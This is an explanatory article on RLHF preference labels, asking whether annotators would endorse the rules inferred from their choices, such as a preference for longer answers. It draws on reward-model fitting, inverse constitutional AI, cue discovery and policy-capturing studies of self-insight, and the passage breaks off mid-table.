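# Would annotators endorse the rules inferred from their own choices?

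## The question, the terms and a worked example

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. A rater (elsewhere often called an "annotator" or "labeller") reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Each pick is a label, and thousands of labels shape how the finished system writes. The method exists because most people can tell which of two answers they like more, even though nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer.

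A program can also analyse the labels to extract an inferred rule, a readable statement of what the rater seems to favour, such as "prefers longer answers". The rater might accept that statement or might object that length was not what mattered. If the rater objects, the developer has two conflicting descriptions of one person's preferences and has to decide which to use in training. Few studies have asked raters of AI responses whether they endorse such rules, so much of the evidence comes from related research on films, moral dilemmas and lotteries.

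### From a label to a training signal

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Next, they collect labels and fit a reward model, a second model that assigns a single number to a response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get high numbers.

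An early and influential case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. It split each ranking into pairs (nine responses give 36) and trained the reward model on them. In the last step, OpenAI also penalised the language model for moving far from its starting point, since a model trained too hard to raise its score ends up raising it in ways no rater wanted. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

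The link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two responses. Then

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, developers adjust it so that it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. Each label adds a penalty of −log P, which is about 0.1 if the model assigned the chosen response a probability of 90% and about 2.3 if it assigned 10%.

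The formula has no term for why a rater chose an answer. If one rater chooses the longer answer because it is longer, and another chooses it because it contains one more useful fact, their labels are identical. A label also doesn't show that the chosen answer is right. Lambert points out that the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative, and both may be wrong.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer. AI systems supply many of the preference labels, though the leading developers do not disclose what share. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and qualities that are hard to quantify, and style is where a rater's habits could most easily differ from the rater's principles.

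### Four terms and three questions

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and drop all reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of which tasks language models choose, uses a weaker sense, a disposition to choose one thing over another, which is enough for raters too. A stated preference is one that a person reports in words or on a scale. An inferred rule puts a revealed preference into words, so the person can read it and say whether they endorse it.

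A rater endorses an inferred rule if, after seeing it, they accept that it should govern choices of this kind. Endorsement differs from a person's real interests, which Beshears, Choi and colleagues call normative preferences in *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008). They argue that choices often fail to reveal these interests, though economists usually assume they do. Endorsement is some evidence about a person's real interests, but people can endorse bad rules.

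After inferring a rule from a rater's choices, a researcher can ask whether it predicts the rater's labels, whether the rater recognises it as a description of those choices, and whether the rater approves of it. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers. A smoker may agree that "smokes after dinner" accurately describes their past year and still wish they hadn't smoked.

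Counting the labels a model gets right shows how well it predicts a rater's choices. The count is most informative on labels that were not used to fit the model, and the share of those it gets right is its held-out accuracy. Testing recognition or approval requires asking the rater. "Is this what you did?" tests recognition by asking for a report about the past. To test approval, the rater must be asked to commit to a standard, with a question such as "Should answers be judged this way?"

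People can prefer one profile of their tastes to another that predicts their choices about as well. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), people chose between films while a program proposed statements about their tastes. One group could keep or delete each statement. Their edits did not improve held-out accuracy (the change was −0.7 percentage points, not statistically different from zero), yet they preferred the edited profile to the unedited one. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this endorsement, but the participants judged which profile they preferred and how accurate its predictions were, which is closer to recognition than to approval.

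### One hundred pairs

In a hypothetical example, a rater labels 100 pairs of answers, and a fact-checker has independently established which answer in each pair is more accurate.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Rater picks the longer | Rater picks the shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is also more accurate | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Longer answer is less accurate | 40 | 26 | 14 |

The rule "prefer the longer" fits 80 labels (54 + 26), and "prefer the more accurate" fits 68 (54 + 14). Most labels, 54 of them, fit both rules, so only the 40 pairs where the rules conflict can distinguish between them.

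The Bradley–Terry formula turns the table into weights. A cue is a measurable property of a response that may influence a judgment, and this example has two. Let L be the number of points an answer gains by being the longer and A the number it gains by being the more accurate. Where the cues agree, the longer answer leads by L + A; where they conflict, it leads by L − A. The formula then requires

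L + A = ln(54/6) ≈ 2.20

L − A = ln(26/14) ≈ 0.62

so L is about 1.41 and A about 0.79. Accuracy counts with this rater, but length counts for more. Between two equally accurate answers the model would give the longer one an 80% chance, and between two equally long answers it would give the more accurate one 69%. Both figures are extrapolations, since the rater never saw a pair of either kind.

A reward model with these weights scores a long, less accurate answer 0.62 points higher than a short, more accurate one. Training a language model on that score would reward it for padding its answers.

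Two weights can always reproduce two proportions exactly, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the rater was weighing length against accuracy. The ranking of the cues is also less certain than it looks, because a rater who gave them equal weight would still pick the longer answer in 26 or more of the 40 conflicting pairs about 4% of the time.

Now the rater sees the result and says that length should not count. The rater is refusing to approve the rule but may still recognise it, since the remark could mean "I never did that" or "I know I do that and I shouldn't". The principle that length should not count can also be strict or loose. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, uses a strict version in which length makes no difference to the reward when correctness is the same, so that wordiness alone cannot lift a wrong answer over a right one. A rater might instead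 let length break ties but never outrank accuracy. Removing a length preference entirely can also overshoot, and the same study found that some state-of-the-art reward models penalise wordy correct answers.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real counterpart to this example. Clinicians picked the better of two AI answers to a medical question and also scored both answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answers were systematically longer. Across 5,168 comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues tested how well different groups of cues explained the picks, using a measure on which 0 means no better than guessing. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, compared with 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness.

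That looks like the invented rater, with two large differences. First, the clinicians themselves rated clarity and completeness, which are good reasons to prefer an answer, so the 0.588 does not measure length. Second, they chose the answer they had scored lower for accuracy in only 2.1% of comparisons, although in 39.0% the chosen answer scored no higher than the other. The invented rater picks the less accurate answer 32% of the time. Part of that gap may arise because the same person made the choice and gave the scores, and few people like to mark down an answer they have just chosen. An outside fact-checker might find that the clinicians chose the less accurate answer more often.

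Ordinary labels can show a much weaker skew. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen responses averaged about three words longer than rejected ones. Small skews still matter because training can magnify them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF turned a slight skew towards length into a dramatic one.

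### What the rejection could mean

The invented rater's refusal could mean that the labels were mistakes, that the program inferred the wrong rule, that the rater lacks self-knowledge, or that the rater is giving the respectable answer. The evidence in the following sections is useful mainly because it helps distinguish these explanations.

The labels might be mistakes. Beshears and colleagues describe behaviour as the joint product of what people really want and factors such as inattention, misinformation and faulty analysis. Their example is a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. Surveys find that workers on average think such stock is safer than a diversified fund, so her choice reflects a false belief at least as much as a taste for risk. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about RLHF in *Position*. RLHF relies on the assumption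 that a rater has a preference and that the task captures it, but they argue that people sometimes have no preference and answer because the form requires it.

Random slips cannot explain the invented rater's choices, though. Someone who cared only about accuracy and slipped 10% of the time, the rate in the 60 easy pairs, would pick the longer answer in about 4 of the 40 conflicting pairs. This rater did so 26 times. If those choices were mistakes, the mistakes would have to consistently favor longer answers. That could happen if the rater wanted accuracy but had no time to check the facts and took length as a sign of care. Given time and a fact-check, such a rater should reverse many of those 26 labels.

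Or the program may have identified the wrong cue. Any two answers differ in many ways, and a choice between them does not show which difference decided it. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most of us would guess that the student wants small classes and a liberal arts focus, but a preference for names early in the alphabet would explain the choice equally well. The invented rater may have been rewarding completeness, which tends to make answers longer. In that case "length should not count" is true of the rater, and the labels need no correction. The natural test is to pad an answer without adding content and see whether the rater still chooses it.

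In a failure of self-knowledge, length did drive the picks and the rater would make the same picks tomorrow, but the rater sincerely denies that length mattered. Some evidence suggests that people are poor judges of this. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) let 267 people hand decisions about lotteries to one of two AI agents, one that had seen their past choices and one that had read their written instructions. People picked the agent that better predicted their choices no more often than chance. This evidence is indirect, because people also had to guess what an AI could do with each kind of information.

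Finally, the rater may know that length mattered and prefer not to say so. Raters are usually paid workers with written instructions. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors, gave them detailed guidance and asked them, in the final evaluations, to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater in such a job who admits to favouring long responses is admitting to bad work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an answer to "what do you prefer?" can count as a report from introspection or as one more piece of behaviour. On this explanation, the denial is behaviour, and the rater has separate motives for it. Raters should then be less likely to deny that length mattered when they are anonymous, or when something they care about depends on an accurate answer.

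These explanations can all be true of the same rater. Of the 26 awkward labels, some may be mistakes the rater would take back, others may have been given for completeness, and a few may reflect a liking for length that the rater would never admit. What a developer should do with each label depends on which explanation applies, and the rater's "no" to the rule doesn't show that.

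## How rules are extracted from labels

The invented rater's 100 labels came with two cues already measured. A real dataset has thousands of labels and no list of what the raters cared about, so software has to find the cues before it can weigh them. Researchers have tried letting a language model guess principles from examples, training a small neural network to learn how paired answers differ, and drawing up a list of concepts in advance. They tested the resulting rules mainly by how well they predict labels. People in the film study by Wojtowicz and colleagues could delete a statement about their tastes, but none of the three methods below gave raters that chance.

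### Guessing principles and keeping those that fit

In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles (a constitution), and a language model follows it when labelling responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, ran this backwards. They started from the labels and looked for the constitution that best reproduces them. In their formulation, the software should choose the list c, of at most n principles, that maximises

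agreement(original labels, labels from a language model that follows c)

Nobody can try every possible list, so the search takes five steps:

1. A language model sees one pair of responses and the rater's pick, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for every pair.
2. Software groups the principles by similarity of meaning.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
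4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for one of the responses or marks the principle as not relevant.
5. The software compares the votes with the labels. It drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

A high agreement score can be misleading, because the language model may favor the same answers as the raters even without a constitution. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with labels from four raters each, GPT-4o agreed with the raters about as well without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues also flipped every label, so that the less popular answer counted as the winner. GPT-4o then matched 27% of held-out labels without a constitution and 66% with one inferred from 65 flipped labels. The principles clearly carried information about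 the labels, although GPT-4o still got a third of the held-out labels wrong when using them.

The researchers also used the method to look for biases. They generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested those on about 13,000 pairs. One principle was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched 57% of labels from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and 58% from PRISM, a set of conversations on values and controversial topics. It applied to about 97% of pairs in both datasets. On AlpacaEval it matched 52%, little better than guessing. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to only 12% of AlpacaEval pairs but matched 73% of the labels on those pairs.

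Findeis and colleagues suspect that raters did not consciously follow the principles favouring wordy answers, but they did not report asking any raters. Their software shows users a warning that a constitution describes a dataset and not how anyone reasoned.

### Finding the cues before naming them

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for cues in the data before describing them, because a language model asked to guess principles can miss some. The software turns each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses such a list using only a few active numbers, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference. About four are active in any one pair.

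GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a particular difference is large and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the description if the results don't track the network's own numbers. So far the labels have played no part. They come in only at the last step, when a regression estimates the effect of each cue:

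P(rater picks A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, z is how much more strongly A shows the cue than B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. A positive β means raters tended to favour the cue among answers of equal length.

Separating the steps shows what a dataset can measure. For example, if both answers in every pair are equally formal, no number of labels will show whether raters like formality.

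Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the readable cues achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, the figure was only 30%, so the readable cues left most of what the reward model could predict there unexplained.

Raters rewarded some cues that a developer might not want. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and avoiding sexual content lowered it by 14. Headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered the predicted chance of winning by 14 points, which could teach a model to sound confident.

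Movva and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in the Arena pairs that showed the refusal cue most strongly, in which one response typically refused a toxic request and the other complied. A reward model trained on the original labels got 8.9% of the safety questions right on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models on which guessing gets 25%. One trained after 1,000 swaps got 46.2%, with no loss on the rest of the test. Applying the same swaps to Arena's public ranking of models moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

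The researchers decided that these labels were wrong, but the voters might disagree. Someone who asks for a lurid story, and gets a refusal from one model and the story from the other, could well stand by their vote for the story.

The study's closest evidence of the raters' own views comes from Community Alignment, a dataset in which some raters explained their choices in writing. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the cues active in each pair. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, against 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive cues. So the cues tend to concern things that raters notice, but the comparison ignored direction. The cue "does not discuss AI" would count as a match even if the rater had praised the discussion of AI. Three outside machine-learning researchers also reviewed 47 cues and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. They were judging whether the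 descriptions would help someone study the data, not whether raters would endorse them.

### A separate model for each rater

A rule inferred from many annotators' labels may be wrong about an individual annotator. Community Alignment's raters strongly favoured lists over paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% leaned the other way. Those raters would be right to reject "prefers lists" as a description of themselves. Findeis and colleagues inferred separate constitutions for two Arena users, but from only 9 and 12 labels and without held-out tests.

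*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) fits a model to each rater's safety labels. In the study, carried out largely at Apple, raters marked individual texts as safe or unsafe rather than comparing two. GPT-4o listed the safety-relevant words and phrases in the BeaverTails dataset. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and merged related terms (bullets and gunpowder became "ammunition"), which left 483 concepts. Software recorded which concepts each text contained, about ten on average. The concepts are meant to be factual, and the model of each rater is meant to capture whether a mention of ammunition makes a text unsafe in that rater's judgment.

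That model takes one of two forms. One is a logistic regression without negative weights:

P(unsafe) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈₃x₄₈₃), with every w ≥ 0

Each x is 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Concepts can only add to the case for "unsafe", so a text counts as safe unless it contains enough of them. The alternative is a set of OR-of-ANDs rules, such as "unsafe if (A and B) or (C and D)", in which matching every concept in any one bracket is enough.

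Oesterling and colleagues describe the accuracy as above 80% for language models acting as raters, but the detailed results are more mixed. Across five models, held-out accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% on BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, and from 74% to 80% on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. Accuracy reached 90–91% on the human labels supplied with BeaverTails, but those are the dataset's official labels rather than labels from one identified rater.

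Because a language model can relabel as many texts as needed, the researchers could test the fitted model with an experiment. They had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that had led the fitted model to label them unsafe, and then had the language-model rater label the edited texts. In most cases, the rater and the fitted model gave the edited text the same label. This is better evidence than held-out accuracy that the concepts affected the rater's labels, although GPT-4o sometimes only added a disclaimer and left the content unchanged.

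The results on people come from DICES, a dataset in which 123 raters each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers used a new list of concepts, fitted OR-of-ANDs rules to each person's labels and compared those rules with rules fitted to experts' labels. The main paper gives no held-out accuracy for these individuals, and 350 labels is not many for rules this flexible, so we can't assume the 80% figure applies to them.

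Some DICES raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, even when the AI had responded well. Others objected when the AI changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute the first pattern to a misread instruction and the second to a vague policy. Both explanations are plausible, but the team could have checked them with the raters. A rater who penalised the user's behaviour might say they had misunderstood and take the labels back, or might hold that an AI should not play along with such a user at all. The team avoided asking for explanations partly because self-reports can be unreliable, and it left user studies to future work.

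### Why several rules fit the same labels

Suppose that in all 100 of the invented rater's pairs, the longer answer was also the more complete one. "Prefers the longer" and "prefers the more complete" then fit exactly the same 80 labels. The regression can't separate them either. It gave the longer answer 1.41 points, and that number is now the sum of a weight for length, L, and a weight for completeness, C:

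L + C = 1.41

Any rater whose weights on length and completeness add up to 1.41 would have the same probability of producing these labels, whether they care only about length (1.41 and 0), only about completeness (0 and 1.41), or about both. More pairs of this kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't help the developer determine the split. Comparisons between padded answers and short, complete ones would help, but if the rater saw only five and picked the padded answer in three, the developer would still learn almost nothing about the split.

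In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 points. The raters were probably marking down irrelevant advice. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that one user had asked for outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping. Another wanted help building a website, and the losing answer opened with the environmental impact of being online. A dislike of environmentalism would also be a surprising explanation, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. "Dislikes sustainability" and "dislikes irrelevant advice" fit those labels about equally well, so a reward model could easily learn the wrong rule, even though the two predict different choices on a question where the environment does matter.

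The choice of software matters too. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) splits inverse constitutional AI into three steps: proposing principles, applying each one to a pair, and combining the votes into a label. It then compares results across six language models and three datasets. Two of the researchers behind the original method worked on the paper.

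| Comparison, using the original method's principles | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same principle, same model run again | 80.5% of votes |
| Same principle, different model | 72% of votes |
| Same list, labels from a language model or from a majority vote of the principles | 73% of labels |

The table counts votes only from pairs where both runs treated the principle as relevant. Even so, a model reversed about a fifth of its own votes when it read the same principle again. Switching to another model added roughly eight points of disagreement, so most of the instability did not come from the switch. The gap between a language model and a majority vote arises instead because a list of principles doesn't specify which one takes priority when two conflict, and the language model makes that choice itself.

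Changing the model that proposes the principles can change which preferences are attributed to the same raters. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1's list suggested that raters favour responses that express understanding of the user's concern and focus on relationships. GPT-4o-mini's list suggested that they favour responses that invite elaboration and offer practical cashflow advice. The lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out labels, respectively. Clifford and colleagues chose this pair of runs because the scores were so close, so the example shows that different lists can perform almost equally well, but not how often this happens.

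Many principles are also close to noise. DeepSeek's 30 principles for AlpacaEval averaged 88% accuracy on the labels used to select them and 59% on new labels. Half of them applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs, so a rater would have good reason not to recognise them.

Rules of different forms can also fit the same labels about equally well. With GPT-4o-mini as the rater, Apple's regression was 82% accurate on BeaverTails and its OR-of-ANDs rules were 83% accurate. The regression describes a rater who adds up evidence, while the OR-of-ANDs rules describe one for whom a single violation is enough. Someone could endorse either policy and reject the other. The need for readable rules also favours some forms over others. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd,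 because no branch can end until more than half of the principles have voted the same way. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 endpoints. A tree small enough to read will therefore make a rater who tallies many small considerations look like one who follows a few.

### The same pattern under different names

Once the software has found a pattern, a person or a program has to describe it, and the wording affects what the rater is being asked to accept. For example, one principle concerns responses that are "overly lengthy". "Overly" means too much, so hardly any rater would agree that answers should be overly lengthy. Yet the language model that tested this principle found it relevant to 97% of Arena pairs. It is unlikely that so many pairs contained an answer that was too long, so the model was presumably treating "overly lengthy" as "longer".

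In the same test, the principle of selecting the response that "contains redundant information" matched only 40% of the Arena labels to which it applied, so voters usually chose the less repetitive response. The principle applied to just 13% of the pairs. Still, for people who like longer answers and dislike repetition, "more thorough" seems a fairer description of what they prefer than "overly lengthy".

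Refining a rule can make it more flattering without making it much more accurate. Clifford and colleagues tested a procedure that filters out weak principles and rewrites borderline ones using examples where they succeed and fail. Before refinement, one list favoured the response that is "more descriptive and elaborate". Afterwards, it favoured "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy", which raters seem very unlikely to reject. Across all the datasets and models, refinement raised held-out accuracy from 64.5% to 65.5%.

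Wording also matters for the safety cues. Movva and colleagues describe the same Arena cue in one place as "refuses user's request" and in another as "refusing unsafe queries". A voter might readily admit to voting against refusals but be reluctant to admit to voting against refusals of unsafe queries, even though the votes are the same. Movva and colleagues also ran inverse constitutional AI on Arena data, but it missed this preference and produced principles such as addressing the request "with creativity and clarity". Raters would presumably endorse that principle, but the developer would learn very little from it.

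All this is a guess about how raters would react, because none of these studies gave people two descriptions of the same pattern to see whether their answers changed.

### What a rater's rejection can show

When a rater says no to the rule "prefers longer answers", the developer still doesn't know whether the labels were mistakes or whether length influenced them. A model trained on those labels may still learn the rule because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a cue from labels even if that cue didn't cause the raters' choices.

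A rater's rejection of a rule can still provide information that the labels lack. When "longer" and "more complete" predict the labels equally well, held-out accuracy gives no reason to choose between them. If the rater rejects one, that is a reason to prefer the other, at least as evidence of what the rater wants answers to be judged on.

A rater's objection to an inferred rule deserves more weight if it survives a change of presentation. To test this, a developer could describe the pattern in two or three ways, show the rater some of the labels behind it, and then offer a choice between a padded answer and a short, complete one. If the objection disappears when "longer" becomes "more thorough", the rater was objecting to the wording. If the rater rejects every version and picks the short answer, the program probably identified the wrong cue. If the rater rejects every version but still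 picks the padded answer, their principle conflicts with their own choices, and describing the pattern better won't resolve that.

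## What people say they weigh and what their judgments reward

Psychologists were inferring rules from people's judgments decades before anyone trained a language model on labels. They also asked the same people what they thought they were weighing, and found that the answers usually matched the inferred rules only in part. Researchers who extract rules from labels have rarely asked annotators this question.

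That result is commonly taken to mean that people do not know what they like, but it could also arise because the survey question and the measured cue describe different things. If people do not know what they like, a rater who rejects "prefers longer answers" gives the developer very little information. If the question and the cue differ, the rater and the program might both be right. Most of the older evidence can't separate these explanations, but a recent analysis of ratings of AI responses comes closer to doing so.

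### Capturing a judge's policy

The standard method is policy capturing. One person judges many cases that differ in known ways, and a regression estimates how much weight each cue carried. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) used it to study how 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth prescribed lipid-lowering drugs, the kind that reduces cholesterol. The doctors read descriptions of hypothetical patients and marked, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to prescribe. Researchers then fit a separate equation to each doctor's answers:

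judgment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is a cue, such as whether the patient smokes. Each b is the change in the judgment when its cue changes and the others stay the same. Researchers put the cues on a common scale to make the b's comparable, and the resulting weights are the doctor's captured policy. The doctor also rates how important each cue was, and these ratings are the stated policy. In this literature, self-insight is the degree to which the captured and stated policies agree.

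The invented rater of the 100 pairs had captured weights of 1.41 for length and 0.79 for accuracy. Scaled to total 100 points, these weights are 64 for length and 36 for accuracy. A rater who says length should not count would presumably give accuracy nearly all of the 100 points.

*Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed the early studies and found that the weights people stated corresponded only partly to the weights inferred from their judgments. People overstated the importance of minor cues and understated the importance of the few that influenced them most. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), a doctoral thesis on doctors' prescribing, found something similar. Only about four of the twelve or thirteen cues influenced the average doctor. The policies doctors stated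 moderately matched those inferred from their judgments, and the doctors overrated certain cues.

The doctors' stated policies also resembled one another more than their captured policies did. One possible explanation is that doctors who are asked what they do partly describe what a good doctor does. Harries found support for this explanation. Such an answer is wrong as a description of the doctor's own judgments, but it may be a fair guide to the rule the doctor would endorse.

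Another possibility is that people report what they pay attention to. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 30 family doctors selected the information they wanted for each judgment. Their selections resembled their stated policies, but not the weights inferred from their judgments. Similarly, a rater of AI responses could remember checking the sources in every answer and report that sources mattered, even though they picked the longer answer regardless of what they found.

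Nisbett and Wilson made the most famous case against self-reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people have little access to the causes of their judgments and instead infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. Such reports are right only when the plausible cause is the real one. In one experiment, shoppers picked what they thought was the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

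Some of the shoppers who denied the position effect may have been right about themselves, because the effect is known only for the group as a whole and nobody can tell which individual choices it decided. Otherwise, their denials seem much like a rater rejecting an inferred rule.

### Picking one's own policy out of a line-up

Rating the importance of a dozen cues is an odd task, and someone might do it badly but still recognize their own habits. Recognition tests avoid this problem. The researcher infers a policy from each judge's decisions, then asks the judge to pick it out from a set that includes other people's. This is the closest the older literature comes to showing people their own inferred rule. The tests also have a clear baseline, since someone guessing among ten policies would be right a tenth of the time.

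Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, gave students a test of this kind, as they had in a 1989 study. The students picked out the policies inferred from their own judgments more often than they would have by guessing, which is evidence against the view that people have no insight at all.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a test in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own policies from among their colleagues'. They did this both for the policies they had stated and for the policies inferred from their judgments. They were no better at recognizing their stated policies than their inferred ones. If they had known what they said but not what they did, the stated policies should have been easier to recognize.

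Harries found that doctors' stated policies tend to look alike, so a doctor could remember their own statement fairly well and still confuse it with a colleague's. Captured policies differ more, which makes them easier to tell apart. Doctors could therefore remember their stated policies better than their captured ones and still score equally on both. Equal scores also don't show that the doctors did well, since they could have done equally badly on both tasks.

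Recognition tests also don't show whether people endorse the rules they follow. Doctors who correctly pick out the policy inferred from their own decisions accept it as a description, but they haven't said whether doctors should prescribe that way. Those who pick the wrong policy might have chosen it because it looks like better medicine.

### Errors on the statistician's side

Most of these studies test the judge's account against the captured policy, which they treat as the truth. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, objects that both are reconstructions of the same judgments, one by a statistician and one by the judge, and that a mismatch can come from errors in either. As an example, he used a formula as the "judge", so that he knew its policy exactly. The formula used seven cues to estimate whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When he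 analyzed its estimates with the kind of regression that researchers use on people, the regression detected only five of the seven cues. The same analysis would have made a person who truthfully claimed to use all seven appear to have poor self-insight.

Doctors were found to use about four cues out of twelve or thirteen, but some of the others may have had effects too small for the regression to detect.

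The assumed form of the rule also matters. A points system implies that a good score on one cue can make up for a bad score on another. Someone who rules out a treatment on a single fact does not judge that way, but cannot accurately say so on a form that asks for points. When Rakow's team let mental health practitioners choose among descriptions of different kinds of rule, many chose rules in which one fact determines what to look at next or cannot be outweighed by the others. The same ambiguity arose when the Apple researchers modeled the same safety labels in two ways, one adding up evidence and the other applying strict conditions.

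Rakow's objection doesn't account for every mismatch. Harries tested whether the doctors' apparent lack of insight was an artefact of the linear equation and rejected that explanation. Harries also rejected the idea that the doctors had the insight but could not state it.

### Length and the seven sliders

The PRISM conversations allow a similar comparison for AI responses. Before talking to any model, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how much various attributes of a response mattered to them. They then held up to seven conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same request, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the slider settings with the ratings 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 of these opening answers.

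The seven attributes were helpfulness, factuality, fluency, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity and fit with the participant's values. Participants rated nearly all of them as important. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7, and only fit with the participant's values averaged much lower, at 54.2. Chen and colleagues therefore worked mainly with relative importance, which they calculated by subtracting a participant's average score from the participant's score for one attribute, then dividing by the spread of that participant's seven scores.

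They also computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were attempts to measure the attributes on the sliders. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, and for safety they counted phrases such as "be careful". The other five had no slider: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers. A regression then estimated the weight of each feature:

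rating = conversation effect + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation effect restricts the equation to comparing answers to the same request from the same person, so a generous rater or an easy question can't produce the result. The model effect removes the general advantage of coming from a better model, and the position effect removes any general advantage from an answer's place on the screen.

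Length had the largest weight, although participants had no slider to rate its importance. With the other features equal, an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points. Relevance to the request added 3.69 points, lists and headings added 1.93, and refusal language lowered the rating by 2.14. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05), even though participants gave safety an average importance of 80.5. Together, the five features without sliders explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven designed to match the sliders.

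This doesn't show that padding fooled people, because the answers were short. *PRISM-X*, a follow-up experiment (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports that PRISM's creators had told the models to keep their answers under 50 words. The median answer in the analysis had 57. When one answer has 40 words and another has 80, the extra words may well say something useful. Participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative and as covering more viewpoints. They could have been right, or length could have created a false impression of substance. The data can't settle which, because nobody independently checked the answers for accuracy.

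### Three ways to measure an attribute

Chen and colleagues next tested whether people who say an attribute matters also reward it more. They let the weight on each attribute vary from person to person:

weight of attribute k for participant i = βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ

Here Sᵢₖ is the relative importance that participant i gave the attribute, and βₖ is the weight for someone who gave it average importance. If γₖ is positive, participants who gave the attribute more importance on the sliders also reward it more in their ratings. If γₖ is zero, the slider answers don't help predict how much a participant's ratings reward the attribute.

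The result depends on how the researchers measured the attribute in the answers, which they did in three ways. The first measure was the single matching text feature, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. The second was a weighted mix of all twelve features. They used half of the participants to learn which mix went with perceived factuality, for example, and applied it to the other half. The third measure used the reputation of the model that wrote the answer instead of the text, meaning how factual, creative or safe other participants had found its chosen answers.

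| Measure of the attribute | Average γ, in rating points |
|---|---|
| One matching text feature | 0.08 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Weighted mix of twelve text features | 0.42 |
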